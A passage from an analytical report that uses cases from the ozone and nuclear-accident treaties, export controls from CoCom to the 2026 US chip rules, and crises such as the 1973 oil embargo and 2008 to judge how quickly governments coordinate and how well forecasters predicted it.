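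In June 1990 governments met in London and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. They also added chemicals to the list and created a fund of up to $240 million over three years for poorer countries, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In *Climate Change Negotiations*, Smith (2010), who led the American team in London, credits the treaty's success to this process of revision and not to the 1987 text. Benedick said the phase-out went faster than any negotiator at Montreal "could have dreamed possible". If people underestimated governments over ozone, their largest error was about the decade after the treaty. That fits Tetlock's remark about long-term change, but it isn't evidence about how fast governments coordinate in a crisis.

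### What the ozone hole contributed

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish a result so hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

The report appeared in May, two months after the Vienna conference set its 1987 target, so it cannot explain the timetable. Its effect on the talks is disputed. "The hole changed everything," Rowland told the Los Angeles Times, because it persuaded governments that there was a problem. Militello calls its influence on the negotiations negligible. Benedick says that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes.

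UNEP's records support a position between these. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the official who opened the December 1986 session cited the hole as a reason for early action, and Argentina's delegate worried about ozone loss so near the tip of South America. But the American expert had already warned in January 1985, before anyone had published on the hole, that ozone might collapse suddenly once chlorine passed a critical level. The hole probably made an existing argument more persuasive.

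Scientific evidence mattered more after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988, six months after the negotiations ended, an international scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were to blame for the ozone hole. On 31 March Mexico became the first country to ratify the treaty, and the United States followed three weeks later. The parties relied on the panel's evidence when they tightened the treaty in 1990.

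### How many states signed

Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, a register that dates each signature, lists 24 states and the EEC as signing on 16 September 1987. Another 21 states signed before the deadline a year later, bringing the total to 46 signatories. Some accounts give only the September 1987 count, and others give the total.

Newspapers added to the confusion by reporting that 46 nations had adopted the treaty on the first day. The Final Act lists 55 states as participants in the conference. Two days after the signing, Reagan wrote in his diary of an agreement with "23 Nations", which matches the register once the United States is added.

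Ratification followed quickly. In Montreal, a delegate speaking for the EEC, whose members had been the main opponents of controls, said they would ratify in time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989. All twelve had ratified by 30 December 1988.

### The Chernobyl conventions

The nuclear accident conventions had a much clearer trigger than the ozone treaty. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Two days later workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish pressure. Soviet officials gave a full account in August. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions.

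The two 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents impose light duties. The notification convention requires a state to promptly tell the IAEA and any country at risk about an accident that could send significant radiation across a border. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask for help in a nuclear emergency, and the states it asks must quickly say whether they can help, but they do not have to help. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors or provides for inspections. The notification convention took effect in about a month, partly because it needed only three ratifications.

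States did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and even that relies on members reviewing one another's reports. A forecaster in May 1986 would therefore have been right to expect states to agree quickly to warn one another of accidents, but wrong to expect the same speed on binding safety rules.

theoptionspace argues that the speed depended on the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, so it did not have to attend a conference called by its rivals. The agency also had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and staff who could draft treaties. Without such a body, the post suggests, states would probably have needed years. Even the Mine Ban Treaty, which governments deliberately put on a fast track, took 14 months. The IAEA had also published voluntary guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so the drafters did not start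 from nothing.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The IAEA cannot be the whole explanation, because it also existed during two other major accidents that produced no treaty. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, caused a partial meltdown. About 140,000 people left the area, although the plant released very little radiation. No other country suffered harm, and the United States could correct the faults through its own regulator. The IAEA reassessed its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending expert teams to inspect plants at the host country's request.

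The American nuclear industry also set up a body in 1979 to inspect its own plants, and plant operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl. Three Mile Island therefore helped shape the later response, though anyone counting only treaties would record it as a failure to coordinate.

The March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents. IAEA members endorsed an action plan that September, about as quickly as they had adopted the conventions in 1986, but unlike the conventions, the plan was not binding.

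One likely reason is that states had already accepted the easier duties, to warn and to answer requests for help. The remaining step was stricter rules for the reactors, which would cost operators money and limit each government's control over its own industry. Switzerland proposed a binding rule that would make countries upgrade their existing reactors. In February 2015 the members of the 1994 convention could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

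## Export controls

Most governments can restrict a technology without a treaty because they already have laws that let officials stop shipments. Allies coordinate by adopting the same restrictions, each under its own law, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did with chipmaking machines in 2023. Earlier controls aimed at the Soviet bloc, the spread of nuclear weapons, and Russia in 2022 help show whether a fast start makes controls effective.

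### Licences, lists and leaks

An export control forbids companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. Officials publish a control list that describes the items by their technical features, such as how many calculations a chip can do per second. A company with a listed item checks whether the destination, user and intended use require a licence, and applies for one if they do. Officials usually announce in advance whether they will judge applications case by case or with a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse nearly all of them. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutes to which nobody may send American goods without a licence.

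American controls also cover some goods that never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, extends US licensing to products that foreign factories make with American technology. If a factory in Taiwan uses American machines, for example, Washington can require a licence before the factory ships certain chips to China. Another rule covers foreign products whose share of American parts exceeds a set limit. In October 2023 the Biden administration set that limit at zero for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article that compares Cold War controls with today's.

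A control leaks when the buyer can get the goods some other way. Smugglers and front companies are one route, but a foreign competitor can often fill the gap legally. Suppose American firms supply 40% of the machines that China buys, and competitors elsewhere can replace three-quarters of the lost supply. China then loses only

40% × (1 − 0.75) = 10%

of its supply, while the American firms lose all their sales. In January 2023 War on the Rocks (2023) warned that without similar controls elsewhere, foreign firms would have "a strong commercial incentive to backfill" American technology. One government can make a control work alone only if its own companies are the sole suppliers, or if it can apply its law to everyone else's.

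### The Cold War embargo

The United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan met in Paris as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on technologies they would not sell to the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

No single event triggered CoCom. The United States was already pressing its allies for parallel controls in 1948. Early in 1949, an American telegram (State Department, 1949) reported that the British had drawn up a list covering 101 of the 161 items on the strictest American list. The British wanted to discuss a common approach with other governments before acting. CoCom began work about a year later, around the start of 1950.

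American officials correctly expected only partial cooperation from their allies. A 1950 State Department paper left open how far Western Europeans would go along with American policy. It advised keeping to the principle that American controls "may have to be more restrictive", since trade with the East mattered much more to Europe's economies. In a July 1950 State Department telegram, an American embassy complained that Washington could not seek voluntary agreement while implying that it would withhold goods from allies who disagreed, and Washington and its allies still argue about such pressure.

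CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members kept to a narrow list of goods with military uses. During the détente of the 1970s, they requested thousands of exceptions a year. The best-known violation began when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company that had refused to sell advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union, learned that French firms were selling similar equipment there. It then made the sale together with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers for submarines, which NATO then struggled to track. This was a threshold cascade against the embargo, in which one member's cheating gave the next a reason to cheat.

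Estimates of CoCom's effect vary. In 1978 the official who directed the Pentagon's export controls thought they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and espionage had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb foreign technology probably mattered more than the embargo.

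Members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries, including Russia. They keep a common control list, but each decides for itself what to license.

### Nuclear suppliers

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, held their first meeting in London 11 months later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became known, published its guidelines in February 1978, three years and nine months after the test. Members promised to sell listed nuclear goods only to buyers who accepted international inspections of those goods and pledged not to use them for explosives.

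The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own licensing. They do not count as a coalition measure, because the Soviet Union was not an ally. Washington and Moscow could agree because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and neither was restricting the other.

The best-known forecasts of the period covered how many countries would build the bomb but not whether suppliers would agree on exports, so this case can't show that analysts underestimated or overestimated coordination. American officials worried most about France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was selling plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. France joined the London talks on condition that they stay secret.

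The Nuclear Suppliers Group's early guidelines did not cover many goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Pakistan built its uranium centrifuges partly by buying components one at a time, many of them ordinary industrial parts that were on no control list. The group stopped holding full meetings after 1978 and resumed them only in 1991, when the extent of Iraq's secret purchases was becoming clear. In 1992 members extended the controls to dual-use goods and began requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the inspection requirement.

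### Technology controls on Russia

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export chips, computers, sensors, aircraft parts and other technology to Russia. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to all of Russia, so a factory anywhere that made those goods with American technology needed an American licence to sell them to Russia.

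The US Commerce Department exempted 32 countries that had committed to similar controls, including Britain, Japan and every EU member. The EU adopted its own rules on 25 February. South Korea, which was not among the 32, tightened its controls and got an exemption in early March. The exemption gave governments a reason to hurry, because it let their companies deal with their own officials instead of Washington's.

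Officials correctly forecast the export controls. On the January press call where a White House official promised an end to gradualism, officials said they were preparing controls that might cover foreign-made products. They had months to prepare, and joining the controls cost much less than giving up Russian gas would have, since Russia bought less than 0.1% of the world's chips.

Russia's chip imports fell sharply that spring and then recovered. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold Western-brand parts, often at a large mark-up. Investigators in Ukraine found Western chips in Russian missiles, including missiles built after the controls began. The coalition included most of the countries whose companies design and make advanced chips, but not the countries through which chips could reach Russia.

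### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines, software and components used to make them. There was no earlier shock to count from, so this report times the allies' response from the American announcement.

Washington imposed the controls alone, and *Time* soon called them "fundamentally unilateral" and urged the government to remember the Cold War lesson that export controls need the cooperation of other suppliers. The CSIS commentary *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that Japan and the Netherlands were the suppliers that mattered. Their companies made some machines that American firms did not, and could have supplied substitutes for others that American firms could no longer sell.

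Japan and the Netherlands both had a lot to lose from restricting sales to China. China bought 26% of the chipmaking equipment that Tokyo Electron sold in the year to March 2022, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions*. The Dutch company ASML, the world's leading maker of lithography machines, also had large sales there.

Whether the allies would follow was an open question that autumn, and several people answered it on the record.

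- **3 November.** "I think you will see Japan and Netherlands follow our lead," the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said on television, as Free Malaysia Today's *US pressures Japan and Netherlands over China chip curbs* (2022) reported.
- **The same week.** Raimondo privately told American equipment makers that an accord could take six to nine months, according to people who knew of the meeting and spoke to The Japan Times (2022).
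- **November.** Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, expected a deal in the near term, though nobody expected one from that month's talks in the Netherlands, according to South China Morning Post's *US chip-gear makers told to wait for relief from China curbs*.
- **15 November.** Two experts at the think tank CNAS spoke to the Financial Times for Sevastopulo and Inagaki (2022), in *US Tries to Enlist Allies in Assault on China's Chip Industry*. Martijn Rasser was "bullish" about a deal. Emily Kilcrease asked whether anyone else was on board with a strategy of keeping China as far behind as possible.

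The trade publication AJOT reported later that month that talks had stalled after the United States went ahead without its allies, but that American officials were confident of an agreement within a few more months. By 19 December, the Japanese and Dutch governments had reportedly agreed in principle (Electronics360, *Netherlands, Japan join US in China semiconductor trade restrictions*, 2022).

| Step | Date | Days after the US rules |
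|---|---|---|
| Agreement in principle reported | By 19 December 2022 | 73 or fewer |
| Three-way deal reported | Late January 2023 | About 112 |
| Dutch minister announces controls to parliament | 8 March 2023 | 152 |
| Japanese rules take effect | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch rules take effect | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

Raimondo's private estimate implied an accord between May and August 2023. The deal came in January, at least three months earlier than she forecast. Measured against when the rules took legal force, however, her forecast was about right for Japan and a month too early for the Netherlands. She also had reason to be cautious in private, because companies would blame her if she promised quick relief and failed to deliver it.

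These forecasts give little support to the claim that analysts underestimate allies, since most pointed to a deal. Even Kilcrease's doubt was about a more ambitious aim, keeping China as far behind as possible. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict certain machines, which does not commit them to that aim.

Swanson reports in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* that the three governments never publicly announced the January deal because it was sensitive. The deal took more than seven months to become Dutch law, partly because the EU and Japan tie most of their controls to the Wassenaar list. The Dutch minister had to justify going beyond that list on grounds such as public security and human rights. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment apply to every destination, so CSIS suggests they may cover more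 countries than the American ones.

The agreement also left out many parts and materials. In December 2023 Raimondo complained that Japanese and German companies were selling China components for building the most advanced lithography tools. "It's not okay", she said, as van Gerven reports in *US Secretary laments lack of support among allies for export curbs*.

### Tighter, looser and tighter again

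The United States revised the controls repeatedly as companies found ways around them. In October 2023 the Biden administration changed the thresholds for advanced chips and extended licensing to 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun trading chips in unusual volumes. In December 2024 it added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI systems need. Until then Chinese firms could buy this memory in large quantities.

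The United States never enforced its most ambitious export control, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

President Trump then used some of the controls as leverage in negotiations with China. In spring 2025 his administration restricted chip-design software and Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed to satisfy the earlier limits. By August it had lifted both restrictions, reportedly in return for China easing its controls on critical minerals.

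In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 chip. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who met extra security conditions. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that over six months the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Nearly a third of the approvals were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military.

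Very few chips reached China. Reuters found in May that none had, and in July a Commerce official told Congress of "very few" shipments. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping them. Anyone who measured the loosening by approved licences would greatly overestimate how many chips China gained.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

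The best-documented case of suspected smuggling involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Its former head, Alice Huang, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

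The American response was slow. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and later inspected Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump had suggested his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. So enforcement can fail because officials have other aims, not only because smugglers are clever.

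Chinese companies could also legally use chips they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. On 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to Huang, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has three main parts.

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will sell significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.
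- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets reporting conditions.
- Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access to GPUs, the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Officials issued it without the usual prior period of public comment. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The meeting was still friendly, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*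 (2026).

A scandal seems to have hastened the rule, but the House had already passed a bill, introduced in 2025, to close the loophole. The United States acted alone, so the rule isn't evidence of how fast allies coordinate. How well it works will depend partly on whether officials in Malaysia and Singapore help identify who is renting the chips.

### Allied resistance

Congress is considering whether to force allies to go further. The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, Commerce would have to apply American controls to their equipment directly.

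The Dutch government has increasingly resisted US efforts to curb ASML's exports. In November its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 2 December, beside President Macron in Paris, Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticised the MATCH Act again (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*). Days later he announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*).

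China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The company's finance chief argues that tighter limits would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools sooner. He has an interest in saying so, but the Soviet case doesn't refute him, because Chinese firms have been much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet firms were.

The Dutch oppose new controls but still defend the ones they adopted in 2023, so the coalition has not collapsed, though it has stopped growing by consent. An analyst who inferred from the January 2023 deal that the allies would keep following Washington would have been wrong about the next round.

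### Speed and effect

How quickly governments adopted these controls did not predict how well the controls worked. The coalition against Russia had rules in force within days, but Russia was soon buying Western chips through middlemen. The nuclear suppliers took almost four years to publish guidelines that most of the world's nuclear exporters still use, though these also leaked badly at first. Four cases, each with a different target, are far too few to rule out a relationship, and nobody has a good measure of effect that fits all four.

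How quickly countries agreed on controls seems to have depended on how much the controls would cost them. Allies quickly gave up technology sales to Russia, a tiny market for chips, but they have argued for years over sales to China. How well the controls worked seems to have depended on whether anyone outside the coalition could supply the goods. Small traders can supply the few chips a missile programme needs, but only a handful of sellers can supply a reactor.

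Commentators have also been too quick to declare the controls a success, much as forecasters overestimated the damage to Russia's economy. The press called the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, a "lethal blow". Huawei adapted, developed its own operating system and arguably came back stronger. The controls did leave Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and making fewer usable chips. But even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears", as the historian Chris Miller puts it.

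The export control that has held best needed very little coordination. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so Washington had to persuade only the Dutch government, and China had no other supplier. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping the machines to China since 2019, and none has gone there.

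## Crises not chosen for their outcome

People remember the sanctions, lockdowns, treaties and export controls partly because of how they turned out. Some writers on AI have dealt with this by including failures. theoptionspace chose well-documented disasters that come up often in debates about AI and varied in how much cooperation followed. Wilkinson and colleagues, in their Chatham House paper, chose the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19, partly because the responses were so different. Such lists are useful for studying what helps governments cooperate, but not for estimating how often they do, because the share of successes depends on which cases the writers picked.

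### A rule that ignores the response

A fairer list needs a rule that someone could apply without knowing what governments eventually did. For example, a crisis could qualify if it meets three conditions:

- a sudden event in or after 1973 did serious harm in more than one country, or threatened to;
- within a year, at least one government publicly called for joint action;
- the harm was to finance and the economy, security, health, or people forced to migrate.

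The second condition leaves out disasters that every government ignored, so it still makes governments look a little better than they are. Without that condition, though, it would often be unclear what joint response anyone had wanted.

Dozens of crises since 1973 would meet the selection criteria. Seven of them, spread across the four fields, are the 1973 oil embargo, the invasion of Kuwait, the Rwandan genocide, the attacks of September 2001, the 2008 financial crisis, the 2014 Ebola outbreak and the European refugee crisis of 2015. All seven are famous, so fame still influences the sample, but at least one, the Rwandan genocide, is famous for a failed response.

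### The oil embargo and the International Energy Agency

On 17 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers announced that they would cut output. Within days they stopped selling to the United States, which was arming Israel. Western Europe's governments responded separately. Schramm (2023) reports in *The Neglected Integration Crisis* that members of the European Community restricted oil exports to one another, and attributes most of the quadrupling of oil prices to governments' uncoordinated behaviour.

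The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a joint group on energy on 12 December 1973. Ministers from 13 countries met in Washington in February 1974, 119 days after the first cuts, and set up a committee to plan for future shortages. The United States aimed to have the programme in place by 1 November, according to Enders in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the International Energy Review Group Working Group*. Governments signed the agreement on 18 November, eight months after most Arab producers lifted the embargo.

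The agreement created the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members promised to hold emergency stocks and to share oil if supplies fell by 7% or more. The IEA therefore prepared its members for the next oil crisis, but it came too late for the one that prompted it. France refused to join until 1992. The agency has lasted, and in 2022 it published a plan to reduce Europe's dependence on Russian gas (Masterson, 2022, *The 1973 energy crisis sparked the idea for establishing the IEA*).

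Enders's date was about two weeks too early, so he was slightly too optimistic. Time wrote in 1974 that the plan showed that unity among oil consumers was "more than a pipe dream". This implies that some people had thought it was one, but the magazine did not name them.

### Kuwait, Rwanda and September 2001

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council ordered every member state to stop trading with Iraq, by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. The Council's orders bind all UN members immediately, without ratification, because states accept that duty when they join. These orders don't exactly fit any of the three forms of coordination. They resemble coalition measures because they rely on existing powers, but the Council's members are not allies.

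In the previous 45 years the Council had imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia and South Africa. An analyst who went by that record would have given a full embargo on Iraq a very low probability. But the Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union no longer protected its old client. No dated forecast of the Council's decision is well known, so analysts' accuracy in this case can't be scored. The embargo lasted until May 2003, long after Iraqi troops had left Kuwait.

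The Council responded differently to Rwanda. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane, and within hours extremists from the Hutu majority began killing Tutsi. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. Nigeria and other members wanted to reinforce them, but on 21 April the Council voted to cut the force to 270. It reversed itself on 17 May, 41 days after the plane was shot down, and authorised 5,500 troops. By late July only about 550 were there, and a rebel army had already won the war and ended the genocide, in which at least half a million people died.

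Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the peacekeepers, had warned UN headquarters in January of plans to exterminate Tutsi, but he was not forecasting how governments would react.

The Council acted quickly again after the attacks on the United States of 11 September 2001. On 28 September it unanimously ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Governments had adopted a treaty on the same subject in December 1999, but by the day of the attacks only four of the required 22 had ratified it. The Council imposed in 17 days much of what the treaty had not achieved in 21 months. A forecast based on the treaty's progress would have greatly underestimated the Council's speed, but again there is no well-known forecast to check.

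### The financial crisis of 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world stopped lending to one another. Governments and central banks then took three kinds of joint action, and forecasts of each are still available.

The quickest coordinated measure was a cut in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) records that six central banks announced reductions together on 8 October, day 23, and that the Bank of Japan expressed strong support. Two days earlier, economists had expected any coordinated cut to be between half and three-quarters of a percentage point, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stock markets’ plunge puts pressure on Fed to cut rates*. The American cut was half a point. Although analysts had thought a cut likely, they had not known which day it would come, and Hoefert (2008), in *Global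 rate cuts*, a note for clients of the Swiss bank UBS, still called the announcement a surprise.

Analysts were more doubtful that Europe could rescue its banks. European finance ministers had just rejected French and Italian calls for a rescue like the American one. Joseph Tan, an economist at Credit Suisse, said markets were "not convinced Europe can muster a bailout package" of that kind, according to The National's *Hopes rise for cuts*. On 12 October, days after that article appeared, leaders of the euro countries agreed to guarantee bank debt and put public money into banks.

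Tan's doubt was partly justified. The leaders agreed on principles but left each country to design and pay for its own scheme, as other analysts in the same article had expected. *Analysis of the national plans for the stabilisation of markets* (2009), a report by CEBS, the EU's committee of bank supervisors, shows that limits on state guarantees ran from €15 billion to €400 billion and that two countries set no limit. The committee nevertheless judged that the measures had been "very effective" in breaking the downward spiral. By then the United States had dropped its plan to buy banks' bad assets and was investing in the banks directly, which made its rescue more like Europe's.

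The leaders of the Group of Twenty large economies (G20) met for the first time in Washington on 14 and 15 November, day 61. Most forecasters expected little from the meeting. Analysts told The Washington Times (2008) that major breakthroughs were unlikely, because President Bush was about to leave office and opposed radical reform. The head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Dominique Strauss-Kahn, said, "we are not going to create a new international treaty".

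John Kirton (2008), in *Prospects for the G20 Leaders Summit*, sorted the published expectations into four schools, three of which expected little. Kirton forecast "a substantial success". He also made checkable predictions, including that emerging economies would join the Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators, and that the leaders would meet again by April 2009. Both of these came true.

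Whether the summit succeeded depends on the standard. Bretton Woods Project's *International economic architecture* (2008) said it fell short of the "Bretton Woods 2" that some had promised, a reference to the 1944 conference that designed the postwar financial system. *A Summit of Substantial Success* (Kirton and Guebert, 2009) repeated the words "substantial success" from Kirton's forecast, so he was assessing his own prediction. The leaders had also promised not to raise trade barriers, but 17 of the 20 countries broke that promise within the first six months of the crisis.

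### Whether analysts misjudged the response

That count of broken promises comes from *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (2012), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner. He nevertheless argues that "the system worked" and that analysts were wrong to think the response to the 2008 crisis had failed.

Drezner compares the crisis with the Great Depression. World trade and industrial output fell faster at first in 2008 than after the crash of 1929. But four years after the 2008 crisis began, industrial output was 10% higher than at the start, whereas it was about a third lower four years after the 1929 crash. New trade barriers in the first year affected less than 0.8% of world trade, despite the broken promise. In October 2008 the main central banks agreed to lend one another unlimited amounts of currency, so that banks in Frankfurt or London could still obtain dollars. The G20 tripled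 the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion in 2009. Regulators agreed on new capital rules for banks, known as Basel III, in two years, while the previous set had taken more than six.

He gives three reasons why analysts thought otherwise. Most of them live in rich countries, which recovered slowly and grew by an average of 0.5% a year from 2008 to 2012, compared with 5.2% elsewhere. They blamed global institutions for failures that were domestic or European, such as the handling of Greece's debt. They also compared the response with an idealised memory of American leadership after 1945.

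Jonathan Kirshner, another political scientist, replied in Boston Review. He agreed that governments had avoided a second Depression but thought Drezner's standard for success was too low, since anything short of utter collapse counted as the system "working". Kirshner credited improvised decisions by individual states, above all the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to foreign central banks and the American bank rescue. He thought the G20 had mostly asked countries to do what they already wanted, and that the later reforms were cosmetic.

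Kirshner persuasively emphasizes the Federal Reserve's role. It could lend dollars because it creates them, and no international body could have replaced it. But the joint rate cut and the European guarantees were collective efforts, and governments designed both within a month of Lehman's collapse.

Drezner's argument concerns how analysts judge crisis responses afterwards, not what they forecast. Those judgments could still affect forecasts, because analysts who record successful responses as failures will derive too low a base rate from their own histories and then forecast too little cooperation next time. Kirshner's review includes one direct piece of evidence on forecasts, which is that Drezner counted himself among the pessimists in 2008.

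### Ebola and refugees

The WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later. According to theoptionspace, critics thought this was very late. On 18 September, 179 days after the report, the Security Council called on governments to send help but did not oblige them to, and the UN announced an emergency mission. The United States took the lead in Liberia, Britain in Sierra Leone and France in Guinea.

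The best-known forecast came five days later, when the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The whole epidemic produced about 28,600 reported cases. The estimate was conditional, like Kennedy's warning about nuclear proliferation, so the gap does not show that the CDC misjudged how governments would respond. Foreign help explains part of the gap. People in the affected countries had also begun to change how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and new cases in Liberia were already levelling off.

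The trouble with the EU's 2015 refugee scheme came after governments had agreed on it. On 2 September, newspapers around the world published photographs of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned off Turkey. On 22 September, EU interior ministers agreed to move 120,000 asylum seekers from the countries where they had arrived, chiefly Italy and Greece, to other member states, having approved 40,000 a week earlier. The agreement on 120,000 came 20 days after the photographs, but 156 days after the April shipwreck that killed about 800 people and led the EU to start planning the scheme.

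The ministers could move quickly because EU rules allowed a majority to decide. They outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia, even though the decision would require those countries to take people in. The Czech interior minister, Milan Chovanec, wrote that day that everyone would soon see the emperor had no clothes. The scheme fell far short of its target, and member states had relocated fewer than 35,000 of the planned 160,000 people when it ended. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and in 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that they and the Czech Republic had broken the law.

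Parallel action was faster and pulled the other way. Germany reintroduced border checks on 13 September, and Austria and Slovenia followed within a week.

### Talks with a deadline and no crisis

Planned negotiations, unlike crises, have official timetables on record from the start. In December 2007 governments gave themselves two years to agree on a new climate treaty. That optimism had faded by November 2009, when leaders meeting in Singapore accepted that a binding treaty would have to wait. The conference that was supposed to adopt the treaty, in Copenhagen that December, only "took note" of a short political accord that a group of leaders had drafted in the final days. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement six years later.

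The plastics treaty has followed a similar course. Negotiators began work in the second half of 2022 and aimed to finish by the end of 2024, IISD reports. They failed to reach agreement in South Korea that December and again in Geneva in August 2025, in what many had hoped would be the last round, according to IISD's *Compromise eludes negotiators leaving plastic treaty in the balance*.

About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to limit production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. The talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reported in October that the chair, Julio Cordano, thinks a deal is possible there. On 5 December KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reported that environmental groups were angry about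 a new paper from Cordano offering wording that would exclude production limits. Cordano's forecast is one of the few on record whose outcome is still unknown.

Planned talks do not always run late, since the ozone negotiators met their 1987 target.

### All the cases together

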